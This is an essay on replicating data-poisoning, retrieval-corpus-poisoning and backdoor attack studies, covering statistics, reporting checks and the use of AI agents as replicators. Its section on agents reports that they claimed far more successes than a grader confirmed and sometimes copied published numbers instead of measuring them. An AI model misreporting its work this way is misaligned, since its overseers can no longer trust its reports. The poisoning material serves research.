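Here $Q$ is the batch of queries, $a$ is the inserted passage, and $E_q$ and $E_p$ turn queries and passages into vectors. With 50 passages on NQ, the success rate against ANCE still differed, at 34.5% with the old program and 43.4% with the new one. With one passage against Contriever-ms, the averages were similar, but the standard deviation over seeds rose from 1.3 to 21.2 points.

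Li and colleagues attribute the larger spread to using one gradient instead of a sum over queries. But the equation also holds for the gradients, so the two programs should choose the same words if they use the same batches. Some other difference between the programs probably contributed, such as how they group the queries into batches.

The number of word-replacement steps is a more visible choice. Zhong and colleagues used 5,000, while a later paper on a similar attack used 3,000. Li and colleagues tested up to 20,000 and found that more steps generally helped, especially with a single passage. The starting text mattered less. When Zhong and colleagues started with blank placeholders instead of a real passage, success against Contriever with 10 passages fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

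### When the collection changes

These rates apply to older retrievers and particular collections. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found that newer retrievers built on large language models resist corpus poisoning better. They also found that a retriever's weaknesses can vary with the collection. Over five seeds, misspelled queries lowered Contriever's ranking quality by about 42% on MS MARCO and 24% on NQ.

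In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) compared attacks on 67,941 documents from a security question-and-answer site with attacks on 96,561 general Wikipedia articles. Each attack inserts two documents that should both appear for the attacker's query but stay hidden for most ordinary queries. Thornton ran nine attacks on each collection. Both documents appeared for the attacker's query in four attacks on the security site and all nine on Wikipedia, but they stayed hidden for most ordinary queries in six attacks on the security site and none on Wikipedia. Only one of the 18 attacks met both conditions. Measuring only the first condition would make Wikipedia look more vulnerable.

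Thornton then ran 25 more attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles to save computation. Again, all the pairs appeared for the attacker's query and none stayed hidden. The inserted documents appeared for 92–100% of ordinary queries, compared with 50–70% in the full collection, probably because a smaller collection has fewer genuine documents to compete with them. A replicator who shrinks a collection can therefore make inserted documents much easier to find.

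In a larger test of 50 attacks on the security site, the success rate ranged from 72% to 6% depending on how success was defined. At least one of the two documents appeared in the top five results in 72% of attacks, both appeared in 38%, and both appeared while staying hidden from ordinary queries in 6%. The 6% figure represents three attacks and has a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. The paper also gives two different rates for staying hidden, 62% and 48%, in what seems to be the same test, so a replicator would have to ask which one to match.

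## Judging a discrepancy: chance, error or a different choice

A replicated success rate rarely equals the published one. The gap can come from chance, from an error in the published rate or in one of the programs, or from a design choice that the two teams made differently. Testing for chance takes only arithmetic, and checking the published rate for mistakes takes little more work, so a replicator should do both before retraining any models to look for a cause.

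### Chance

The error figures in the 2021 benchmark are standard errors, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for a success rate $p$ over $N$ independent trials. About 95% of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the true one. If an attack succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the measured rate is 70% and the standard error is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 90%. If another ten trials give 50%, that is only two fewer successes, which is no reason to doubt the paper.

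When two rates are compared, both have errors. Suppose a paper reports 60% over 50 trials and the replication gets 45% over 100. Together, the attack succeeded in 75 of 150 trials, or 50%. If the true rates were equal, the difference between the measured rates would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times\left(\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)}\approx0.087$$

The 15-point gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 12. This doesn't show that the two results agree, because the replicated attack could still be far weaker than the original. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −2 to 32 points.

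Running more trials helps only up to a point, because the original result, from 50 trials, has a standard error of 6.9 points that the replicator can't reduce. Even with unlimited new trials, a 15-point gap would be only 2.2 standard errors.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where it gives an error close to zero. When an attack had fewer than five successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues put $p=1/2$ into the formula, so they report 4 successes in 100 trials as 4% ± 5. This is cautious, but the range includes negative rates. A Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 1.6% to 9.8%. If an attack never succeeds in $N$ trials, its true rate is probably below $3/N$, or 3% after 100 trials.

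A replicator who compares 20 rates with the published ones should expect about one to differ by more than two standard errors by chance. But if 18 of the 20 are lower than published, something other than chance is probably involved, even if each gap is small.

#### What a seed covers

In a poisoning experiment, a seed can control the choice of target and base images, the victim's initial parameters and the order of the training data. A paper that reports "five seeds" should therefore say which of these varied.

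If the victim starts from a saved network, a new seed can change the target and the data order but not the network. All the trials then share any weakness of that network, as in the original feature collision and convex polytope experiments. Suppose the attack's success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If a researcher divides $N$ trials equally among $M$ randomly chosen networks, the standard error is

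$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{N}}$$

For example, if the success rate is 60%, $\tau$ is 15 points and there are 50 trials, the standard error is about 16 points with one network, 8 with ten, and 7 with a new network for every trial. The simple formula gives 7 in all three cases, so a researcher who used it with a single network would report less than half of the real standard error. Drawing from ten trained copies, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did, removes most of this underestimate.

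Repeated trials on the same target can also add little information about other targets. In Xu and colleagues' study, most combinations of picture and class succeeded in all eight trials, so the last seven added little. Eight trials on each of 100 targets therefore provide much less information than one trial on each of 800 targets.

Copying the original seed into new code doesn't usually reproduce the original draws, because one extra random call changes all the later ones. The replicator needs the list of images the original program selected, so that both programs can attack the same targets and the comparison is more precise.

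Suppose the original program succeeds on 60 of 100 targets and the new one on 50. If they used different targets, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 7 points. If they used the same targets, and the new program failed on 12 where the original succeeded and succeeded on 2 where the original failed, the standard error is only 3.6 points, and the gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Checking the published number

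Before trying to match a number, a replicator should check whether it is the same everywhere it appears, including the abstract, main text, appendix, earlier drafts and project page. For example, the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues lists the rate for feature collision against a known network on CIFAR-10 as 22.0% in the main results and 16.0% in the appendix. Their project page also lists 22.0%.

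With 100 trials each, 22% and 16% differ by only 1.1 standard errors, so they could be two runs of the same experiment. The other attacks make this less likely:

| Attack | Known network: appendix | Known network: project page | Unfamiliar networks: appendix | Unfamiliar networks: project page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 16% | 22% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 24% | 33% | 4.5% | 7% |
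| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 85% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 3% | 5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2% | 10% | 4% | 9.5% |

For every attack except Bullseye Polytope, both rates are higher on the project page than in the appendix. Against the known network, those four attacks succeeded in 70 of 400 trials on the project page and 45 in the appendix, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. An earlier draft of the paper, which doesn't include Bullseye Polytope, has the same lower rates. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore probably reran the four attacks, perhaps with a changed setup, and left the old results in the appendix. A replicator should aim for 22% but also report the 16%.

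#### Recovering the number of trials

Convex polytope's two success rates under SGD, 19.09% and 12.00%, can be checked through their trial counts. The appendix gives the 12.00% a standard error of 3.25 points, and rearranging the formula gives the number of trials:

$$N=\frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2}=\frac{0.12\times0.88}{0.0325^2}\approx100$$

The 12% is therefore 12 successes in 100 trials, whereas the 19.09% requires at least 110 trials. The earlier draft also has a rate of 13.59%, which is 14 successes in 103 trials, so the 19.09% is probably a real result from a run with a few extra trials. The two runs may have had the same setup, since their rates differ by only 1.4 standard errors.

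Psychologists use a similar check. *The GRIM test* (2016) introduced a test of whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible given the sample size, and applied it to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. A success rate is also an average of whole numbers, since each trial counts as 0 or 1. With 50 trials, for example, only even percentages are possible, so if a paper reports 75%, either the rate or the number of trials must be wrong. If a paper rounds to whole percentages, the check can't detect errors at 100 trials or more.

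The check also works on Schwarzschild and colleagues' dataset-size experiment. They write that all the figures in that part of the paper are averages over 100 trials, but they report a 46.30% success rate for feature collision with five poisons, with a standard error of 6.79 points. The rate fits 25 successes in 54 trials, and the standard error also implies 54 trials. A replicator who assumed 100 trials would underestimate the standard error by about a quarter.

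A result that looks impossible isn't always a mistake. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's success rate against unfamiliar networks is 10.5%, with a standard error of 3.06 points. That standard error implies 100 trials, but 100 trials can't produce a rate of 10.5%. Probably each of 100 sets of poisons was tested on two networks, and 21 of the 200 tests succeeded. Two tests of the same poisons aren't independent, so calculating the standard error from 100 trials is a cautious choice.

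### When the paper and the code disagree

If the gap is too large to be chance and the published number seems sound, the replicator needs to know exactly what the original researchers did. The paper, the code and the researchers' replies can all help, but they sometimes conflict.

A re-implementation should rely first on the paper, because the aim is to test the method it describes, and then on the code to fill the gaps the paper leaves. The authors' replies come last, because people forget settings after a few years. However, if a reply includes a log or configuration file from the original run, that file is better evidence of what happened than the paper or the released code.

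A replicator who wants to find out where a published number came from should trust the code over the paper, since a program produced the number, but the released code may not be the version that ran. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, found that the original authors' code was often incomplete or contained bugs. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later test of the same ability, found 7 papers out of 100 whose released model description or configuration file contradicted a setting in the paper.

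When the paper and the code give different settings, the best response is to run both:

| Result with the paper's setting | Result with the code's setting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| matches | doesn't match | the released code isn't the version behind the number |
| doesn't match | matches | the number came from the code, and the paper describes it wrongly |
| matches | matches | the difference doesn't affect this result |
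| doesn't match | doesn't match | the main cause is elsewhere |

"Matches" here means that the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Each run therefore needs enough trials to tell the two settings apart. With ten trials per setting, both settings would often seem to match.

Some conflicts, such as the misprinted learning rate for feature collision, can be settled without running anything. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe this rate as the smallest used in pre-training, and their schedule halves the initial rate six times, which matches the product but not the printed decimal. The wrong value could still be in the code, so the code is worth checking before contacting anyone.

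Authors are more likely to give a useful answer to a specific question. "Did the run behind the 60% filter the training data, as in the text, or keep all of it, as in the algorithm?" takes less work to answer than a request for all missing details. The replicator should run both versions without waiting for a reply, since one may not come. Li and colleagues never heard back about the suspected typo in the retrieval attack.

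Code can also match a published result because of a bug. *BackFed* reported that bugs in the official code had inflated the success rates of several federated attacks. If a replicator's correct program gets a lower rate and adding the bug restores the published one, the bug explains the discrepancy, but the published rate doesn't measure the attack described in the paper.

### Changing one choice or several

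After using the sources to narrow down the possible causes, the replicator can test those that remain by experiment. The simplest method is to change one choice at a time. With five choices that each have two options, this takes a baseline setup and five variations. At ten seeds per setup, the replicator must train the victim model 60 times.

A grid tests every combination of choices. Five two-way choices make $2^5=32$ setups, or 320 training runs at ten seeds each. That is more than five times as many runs as changing one choice at a time from a baseline, but a grid can show whether the effect of one choice depends on another.

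A grid also gives more precise estimates from the same number of training runs. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, with a success rate near 50%. The one-at-a-time design compares ten runs with ten others, so the estimated effect of a choice has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. In the grid, half of the 320 runs use each option, which lowers the standard error to about 6 points. Splitting 320 runs among the six setups of the one-at-a-time design would lower it only to about 10. However, the grid estimates the average effect of a choice over all the other choices, which may differ from its effect in the original setup.

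The computing time depends on how much of the network the victim trains. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, 100 trials took about 4.5 hours when the victim retrained only the last layer, but 455 hours when it trained from scratch. At those speeds, 320 trials would take less than 15 hours in the first case and two months in the second, plus the time needed to craft the poisons. A replicator with less computing power can run a well-chosen half of the grid. Those 16 of the 32 setups are enough to separate the individual effects of the five choices and the effects of every pair of choices, provided that interactions among three or more choices are small.

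#### Why single effects don't add up

In separate tests, feature collision's 92% success rate fell by 41 points with SGD and augmentation in training, by 88 with a ResNet-18 victim, and by 85 with a flipped target image. These drops add up to 214 points, more than the original 92, so the effect of combining changes cannot be found by adding their separate effects.

A success rate can't go below zero, so once one change has nearly stopped an attack, a second can't lower the rate much further. This can mislead a replicator who starts from a failed attack and works backwards. Suppose the replication uses both a ResNet-18 and the modern training recipe, and the attack almost never succeeds. Restoring only the old recipe raises success to about 4%, so the recipe seems harmless. Restoring only the small AlexNet raises it to 51%, so the architecture seems to explain most of the failure. But on the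 AlexNet, changing from the old recipe to the modern one lowers success from 92% to 51%.

If the original code runs, it is better to start with it and move towards the new setup one choice at a time, keeping each change. The step with the largest drop in attack success is the first to investigate, although the drop might occur at a different step if the changes were made in another order. When there are dozens of differences, the replicator can switch half of them at once, check whether the attack still works, and then split the half that seems responsible. This quickly finds the cause if it is a single choice. If the attack fails only when two choices occur together, the search may separate them and find nothing, so the replicator needs to test combinations of choices in a small grid.

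#### Multiverse analysis

A grid can also show how much a result depends on reasonable choices in general. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced this approach to psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They pointed out that researchers make many decisions when turning raw data into a dataset for analysis, such as whom to exclude and how to form groups, and that other decisions would often have been just as reasonable. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of these decisions and reports all the results.

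A multiverse analysis of a poisoning attack would run every setup that fits the paper's description. If the published success rate falls in the middle of the results, the unreported choices probably weren't unusually favorable to the attack. If only one of 32 setups reaches that rate, the claim depends on details that the paper should have included. When the paper compares two attacks, the replicator can count how many setups rank them as the paper does.

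These counts aren't probabilities, because some options are much more common than others. A replicator can make a result look fragile by including options that hardly anyone would use. It is best to choose the options before seeing the results, and to keep only those that an informed reader could take from the paper.

Chance also makes results vary. If all 32 setups had a true success rate of 50%, ten trials in each would typically give measured rates from about 20% to 80%. A plot of these rates would look like strong evidence that design choices matter, even though none of them did. The variation is evidence of a real effect only if the standard deviation across setups is clearly larger than the standard error of each setup's rate, which is about 16 points here.

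### AI agents as replicators

Running a full grid or writing several independent re-implementations used to take more programming time than most replicators had. AI agents that write and run code on their own could make both practical, but studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the agents' results need checking.

PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without using the original code. The original authors helped write a grading scheme that divided the papers into 8,316 requirements. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. This score is a weighted share of the requirements and includes credit for correct code that gave no results, so it doesn't mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine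 learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

PaperBench leaves out much of the problem of unspecified choices. Starace and colleagues gave every agent clarifications from the original paper's authors, so the agents didn't have to guess the missing details. The scores also come from models that are now old.

For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues tested four newer models on 100 papers from 2025, without such clarifications. Each agent had to reproduce one chosen result within a set tolerance. The success rates depended on what the original authors had released:

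| Released by the authors | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The last row is closest to re-implementation. The table probably understates what agents could do in 2026, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the standard errors are 6 to 8 points.

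The agents' most common procedural mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful attempts that involved rebuilding a method, the agents compared the new part with a number in the paper before running the compute-heavy experiment. Human replicators can do the same, for example by checking that the victim model's accuracy on clean data matches the paper's before adding poisons.

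In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the seed and hardware had changed the result, because nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines. An agent that reports a discrepancy therefore still has to run more seeds and check the published number.

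An agent's own verdict on whether it succeeded is weak evidence. The four agents claimed 128 successes, while the grader, another AI model that inspected the logs and outputs, confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, but the best agent claimed only 19 and had 27 confirmed. In nine attempts, the agent's main failing was repeating a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it. A replicator should therefore ask an agent for the outcome and seed of every trial, and recalculate the success rate from those.

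A small average difference can also hide larger errors in individual attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. Their success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 percentage points on average, with overshoots and undershoots offsetting each other. The average difference was 5.7 points when the direction of each difference was ignored.

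#### When agents disagree

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger test around the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results, much like the three teams that replicated the fairness attack. Some claimed refutations were wrong, but others held up, including a case in which the loss function in the code differed from the one in the theory.

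Hugging Face, which hosted the challenge, gave two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one point for reproducing it at toy scale. Scoring full reproduction and refutation equally removes one reason to favour positive results. But toy-scale tests are risky for poisoning attacks, because shrinking the dataset can reverse which attack is stronger. An agent that uses a smaller dataset to save time may therefore not be testing the paper's claim.

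In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, twelve agent runs on four papers matched all 158 targets that the agents had recorded. The runs still differed in how closely their numbers agreed with the papers. They also divided each paper into targets differently, so a perfect score depends partly on what the agent chose to count as a target.

A replicator could use this variation by having ten agents rebuild the same attack separately and measuring how far their results spread. This would cost perhaps $120, since an attempt in Salunkhe and colleagues' study cost about $12 on average. Differences between the agents' programs would also point to gaps in the paper that one reader might miss. But ten copies of the same model are likely to fill many gaps with the same common defaults, so they would probably vary less than ten human teams would. If the original code was in the model's training data,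 the model might even fill a gap correctly from memory, which would make the paper seem more complete than it is.

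## Recording the choices and wording the verdict

Readers of a replication need to know which decisions its results depend on. A replicator who lists them only at the end will forget many, especially the defaults from software libraries. It is better to start a table of choices on the first day and add a row whenever the program needs something the paper doesn't specify.

### The choices table

The table has seven columns: the item, the paper's statement, the original code's setting, the replicator's choice, the reason, the alternatives tried, and the effect on the result. The replicator can fill in the first five before training any victim model, and the other two as results come in.

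The example below covers the fairness attack by Mehrabi and colleagues. Tafuro and colleagues made the choices, which are given mostly as they appear in the README that imandrealombardo posted with their code. The reasons are illustrative.

| Item | Paper | Original README | Chosen | Reason | Alternatives tried | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | "for t = 1, 2, ..." | 10,000 gradient iterations | 10,000 iterations and an explicit stopping option | the paper has no rule | another stopping method | measured: the attacks' effectiveness changed |
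| Fairness weight λ | 1 | – | 1 | follows the paper | several values, in the original study | measured there: unfairness rises with λ, most clearly at ε = 1 |
| Data split | 80% training, 20% test | – | one saved file with both parts | others can use the same people | – | unknown |
| Group codes | – | a file of group labels | men 0, women 1 | same codes for all datasets | – | unknown; swapping them reverses the fairness term |
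| Gender column | – | index 36 for German Credit | index 0 for all datasets | new preprocessing scripts | – | unknown; none expected if the index fits the data |
| Anomaly detector | a function $B$ | slab filter switched on | no detector option in the commands | – | – | unknown |

The detector is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Mehrabi and colleagues' commands include an option that turns on the slab filter, but the newer commands don't. The filter may now be on by default, or it may be off, and whoever fills in this row has to find out which.

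The record of the group codes should also state which label is positive. With men coded 0 and women coded 1, maximising the fairness term as printed moves women towards the positive side of the decision boundary. If "positive" means good credit and men are the advantaged group, this is the opposite of the attack's aim, unless the program changes the sign elsewhere.

The last column should distinguish "unknown" from "no effect". Suppose switching options changes the statistical parity difference (SPD) from 0.20 to 0.21, with a standard error of 0.05 for the change. The entry should be "+0.01 ± 0.05", because the true effect could be as large as 0.1 in either direction. An entry of "no effect" would lead the next replicator to skip a choice that might matter.

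A program can help find missing rows by printing every setting, including the defaults, at the start of a run. The replicator can then compare that list with the paper and add a row for each setting the paper doesn't mention. Most rows will never have an entry under "alternatives tried", because testing them all would take too long, but readers can see from the empty entries which choices nobody has tested.

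### A plan before the results, and a log after it

The replicator should also write a short plan before training the first poisoned victim. The plan lists the claims to test, the published numbers to match, the main setup, the number of trials, the result that would count as a failure, and the alternatives to try if the first attempt doesn't match. Without a plan, two replicators with the same program can reach opposite verdicts, because one keeps adjusting the unspecified choices until the number matches and the other stops at the first mismatch.

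Mehrabi and colleagues report their results only as curves, so the plan for re-implementing their attack should include target values that two people have read independently from the graphs. Anyone who read the curves after seeing the new results would be tempted to choose the more convenient value.

The plan must also define what counts as a match. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, reran the code behind hundreds of security papers and accepted results within 5% of the published figure. For an attack with a 60% success rate, "within 5%" could mean 57% to 63% or 55% to 65%. Even if the published rate is right, a perfect re-implementation with 100 trials would fall within the narrower range about half the time and the wider one about three quarters of the time. A fixed tolerance is therefore too strict for an attack with few trials,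 though it works for a model's accuracy on thousands of test images.

A dated entry in the code's version history is enough to show that the plan came first. Researchers can also register a plan publicly, as *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) did for an audit of programs that demonstrate software vulnerabilities.

Plans change once the work starts, so the replicator needs a log as well. Each entry gives the date, the change, the reason, the runs it affects, and whether the replicator had already seen results. Readers learn much more from an entry such as "12 May, after 30 of 100 trials: fixed a bug that clipped the trigger; repeated all 30" than from a clean final program. The replicator should keep the old results in the record and mark them as out of date.

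Repairs to the original code also belong in the log, because a report that the code "ran" doesn't show whether it needed changes. In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that 22% of the artifacts they tested (code, data or other material released with a paper) ran unchanged and another 13% ran after small edits.

### Files to keep

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that new studies include at least the code with exact versions of its dependencies, the exact data split or a script that recreates it, and a record of the seeds and computing environment. It also advises keeping the code that produces a study's figures separate from any general-purpose library.

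A list of row numbers is a safer record of the data split than a seed. Only 22% of the artifacts in Olszewski and colleagues' 2023 study had a data split that others could repeat exactly. One paper cited a dataset without naming which of its several versions it used, and another included its raw data but didn't explain the split.

Exact software versions matter more as code ages. Olszewski and colleagues found code from as late as 2022 that still needed TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library that the standard installer no longer provided. Mehrabi and colleagues list ranges for most packages, such as any version of the data-handling library Pandas from 0.23 to 1.1.4. Tafuro and colleagues supply a file that rebuilds the environment in which they tested their code. A container, which packages the program with all the software it needs, is safer still.

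The results file should have one row per trial, with the seed, the target, the victim's prediction before and after poisoning, and the outcome. For the fairness attack, it should have one row per test person, with their group, true label and both predictions. Anyone can then recalculate the SPD and the equality of opportunity difference, or see how the latter changes if the other label counts as positive. For 200 test people, the file is a few kilobytes.

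The results should include victims trained without poisons and scored by the same program, because a scoring script can wrongly count images that the clean model already misclassified. Chen's audit found similar errors. In 20 of 30 tests, a program still reported a vulnerability after someone had fixed it, and in 7 of 19 tests it reported one on harmless input. Overall, the programs' built-in checks recognised 60% of genuine cases but also raised a false alarm in 55% of the others, which is little better than guessing.

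Chen also found that in 58 of 102 cases, the vulnerability's catalogue number inside a script didn't match the one on the script's folder. A replicator with hundreds of runs can avoid such mismatches by having the program write its settings into every results file.

The record of correspondence with the original authors needs only the date, the question, the answer and the row of the choices table that the answer changed. If nobody replied, the record should give the date of the last attempt. The replicator should ask for permission before publishing an e-mail word for word.

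### Wording the verdict claim by claim

A paper usually makes several claims, and a replication can confirm some and contradict others. The verdict "The paper is not reproducible" doesn't show which claims failed. Even a single listed claim may need splitting. Nalmpantis and colleagues set out to test whether the fairness attacks "affect a model's fairness and outperform existing attacks", which is two claims that need separate verdicts.

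A claim's original wording also determines what would refute it. Mehrabi and colleagues report that their influence attack harms fairness more than the attack by Solans, Biggio and Castillo, but that their anchoring attacks do so only "in most of the cases". One dataset on which the older attack harms fairness more would contradict the first claim but not the second.

Missing a number and refuting a claim are different results, and either can happen without the other. The examples below use invented numbers:

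| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The attack works, but less well than published | "The attack increased the SPD in all ten runs, by 0.12 on average. The published increase was 0.20. The claim that the attack harms fairness held, but the number did not match." |
| The number matches, but a rebuilt rival does better | "The new attack reached its published rate of 60%. The older attack reached 72% with the same data and tuning, so the claim of superiority failed in this setup." |
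| The replication is too small | "Four of ten trials succeeded, which fits a true rate from 17% to 69%. This is too uncertain to judge the published 60%." |
| The attack never works | "The attack had no measurable effect in any of 16 setups that fit the paper's description. The original setup may differ from all of them." |

The last example contains no claim that the original result is false. Olszewski and colleagues likewise note that the success or failure of a replication doesn't prove the original result right or wrong. A stronger statement needs stronger evidence, such as a bug in the original code that accounts for the published number.

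A verdict of "partly supported" needs an explanation, because it could mean that an effect was weaker than published, appeared on only some datasets or could not be fully tested. *Reassessing Fairness* attributes its mixed verdict on the attack's superiority to "limitations in baseline reproducibility", so readers can tell that the problem lay in reproducing the rival attacks and not simply in the new attack losing the comparison.

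Recent work on object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects and labels them, also reports separate verdicts for different attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) summarises *BadDet+*, a re-examination of earlier poisoning attacks that found them substantially less effective than first reported. One attack could still make the model mislabel an object, but the correct label often remained in a second box. Others, meant to make objects disappear, were unreliable even when the attacker poisoned an extreme share of the data.

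The duplicate boxes count as a success if the attacker only needs the wrong label to appear, but if the correct label also has to vanish, the attack often fails on the same images. A verdict should therefore state its definition of success and, if the original definition was unclear, give the result under each reasonable one. A clear definition is even more useful here because *BadDet+* also proposes a new attack, which gave its creators a reason to look for weaknesses in the older ones.

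### Existing forms

The ML Reproducibility Challenge has used a one-page summary at the front of each report, with headings for scope, method, results, what was easy, what was difficult, and communication with the original authors. Replicators must name the claims in the scope section before they give the results, and the last section makes it harder to hide that they never contacted the original authors. But the form has no field for unspecified choices, so a team can mention "numerous assumptions" without listing any. A table of these choices would fit well as an appendix.

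The challenge doesn't seem to favour clear-cut verdicts, since Tafuro and colleagues' mixed one won an Outstanding Paper Award.

ReScience C's [Re] and [¬Re] labels reduce several claims to one symbol, but its records give more detail. The records for Kirca and colleagues and Nalmpantis and colleagues each link to the reviews and to an archived copy of the code, which remains available if the team deletes its repository. The data fields are empty in both. The data may be in the code archives, but a separate entry would make the exact split easier to find. If a verdict is disputed, readers can check the public reviews to see which objections the reviewers raised and how the replicators answered.

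The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist for original papers. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. The questions cover data splits, hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate) and how the authors chose them, the optimiser, error bars, computing resources, and access to code and data.

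The checklist reminds authors to report these details, but it relies on them to notice what is missing. An author whose attack paper gives an 80–20 split and $\lambda=1$ but omits the step size and the stopping rule could sincerely answer "yes" to the question about experimental details. Authors tend to overlook such gaps because their own program already contains the missing settings. A colleague who tries to write down every setting from the paper alone would find many of these gaps in an afternoon.

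Conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) may also award badges for artifacts. One badge means the material is available, another that it works, and a third that an independent team has reproduced the results. Only the third is evidence about a published number. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the process is optional and that at most venues it happens after a paper is accepted, so a poor artifact can't affect that decision.

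### How much security papers report

Olszewski and colleagues' 2023 study covers 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Two people checked each paper. Hyperparameters were fully described in 312 papers (42%), partly described in 165, and not described in 267. The training procedure was missing from 168 papers. Olszewski and colleagues rated a description as partial if it lacked a stopping procedure or the number of epochs, so they would not have rated the description in Mehrabi and colleagues' paper as complete.

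Olszewski and colleagues then tried to run the code. Their 2025 study repeated the exercise for papers on all topics at four applied security conferences:

| | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013–2022 | 2013–2023 |
| Papers | 744 | 2,009 |
| Papers with artifacts | 298 (40%) | 579 (29%) |
| Artifacts that ran | 44% | 35% |
| Accepted difference from the published result | 5% | 10% |
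| Share of all papers with matching results | 8% | 3.9% |

The two studies cover different conferences and topics, so the lower figures in the second don't mean that reporting got worse. Both understate what a determined replicator could achieve, because the testers generally gave up after an hour of setting up and debugging. They still show that a link to code doesn't replace a written description. In the 2023 study, 57% of the artifacts produced output that didn't match the results in the paper, including one program that was meant to demonstrate a gain in performance but only printed "DONE!".

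More recent work has similar gaps. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that defend computer systems with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic artificial data. Its current version covers publications up to June 2026. Of 231 experimental studies, 89.6% compared their method with another, but only 13.4% tested the effect of removing a component, 7.4% had public artifacts and 6.9% reported repeated runs.

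The missing details made it impossible to combine the results. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues identified 150 possible comparisons between studies, and none met their requirement for equivalent data splits and preprocessing. They therefore gave no overall estimate of how well these defences work. None of these three counts covers poisoning attacks separately, so attack papers may be better or worse documented.

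Badges have had mixed results. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the availability of code after a leading security conference began evaluating artifacts in 2020. In 2025, they compared two conferences that had evaluated artifacts since 2017 with two that had not. At one of the conferences with evaluation, over 90% of artifacts were evaluated, and those were more likely to run. The other did about as well as the two without evaluation. Researchers choose whether to submit their artifacts, and careful researchers may be more willing to, so even the positive result doesn't prove that evaluation improved the code.

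### Is a full record worth the cost?

One objection is that full records take more time than they save. Most papers are never replicated, and documenting them takes time away from new research. Documentation also doesn't always last. The 2025 study found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues followed the official instructions for 19 evaluated papers and could confirm the badges of only 15. The other four failed mainly because of missing permissions and outdated packages.

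Checking papers takes a lot of time. The 2023 study took about eight person-years, or roughly 18 hours per paper at 1,700 working hours a year. Choices tables plausibly make replications more successful, but no study seems to have tested this.

Some parts of a record take much more work than others. Saving the split, the settings and the outcome of every trial takes a few lines of code. A row in the choices table takes minutes if the replicator writes it when making the choice, but can take hours to reconstruct a year later. Keeping software runnable for ten years takes the most work, but a written table doesn't depend on it. A replicator with little time can therefore skip the polished software package and keep the table and the results files.

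A written description can also be enough to rebuild a method. Olszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without using their code, and succeeded for more than 60%. This rate isn't comparable with the 20% of artifacts that gave matching results in 2023, since the papers, criteria and time limits were different. But it suggests that a good description is useful even when the code no longer runs.

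When a paper leaves out design choices, each team that replicates it has to work them out again. All three teams that replicated the fairness attack had to do this, and Nalmpantis and colleagues' report lists the missing details for future replicators. If the original authors had spent a day on such a list, they could have saved each team some of that work. A list like this would save far more work than it takes to write if the attack is popular and others use it as a baseline, but it would save none if nobody rebuilds the attack.

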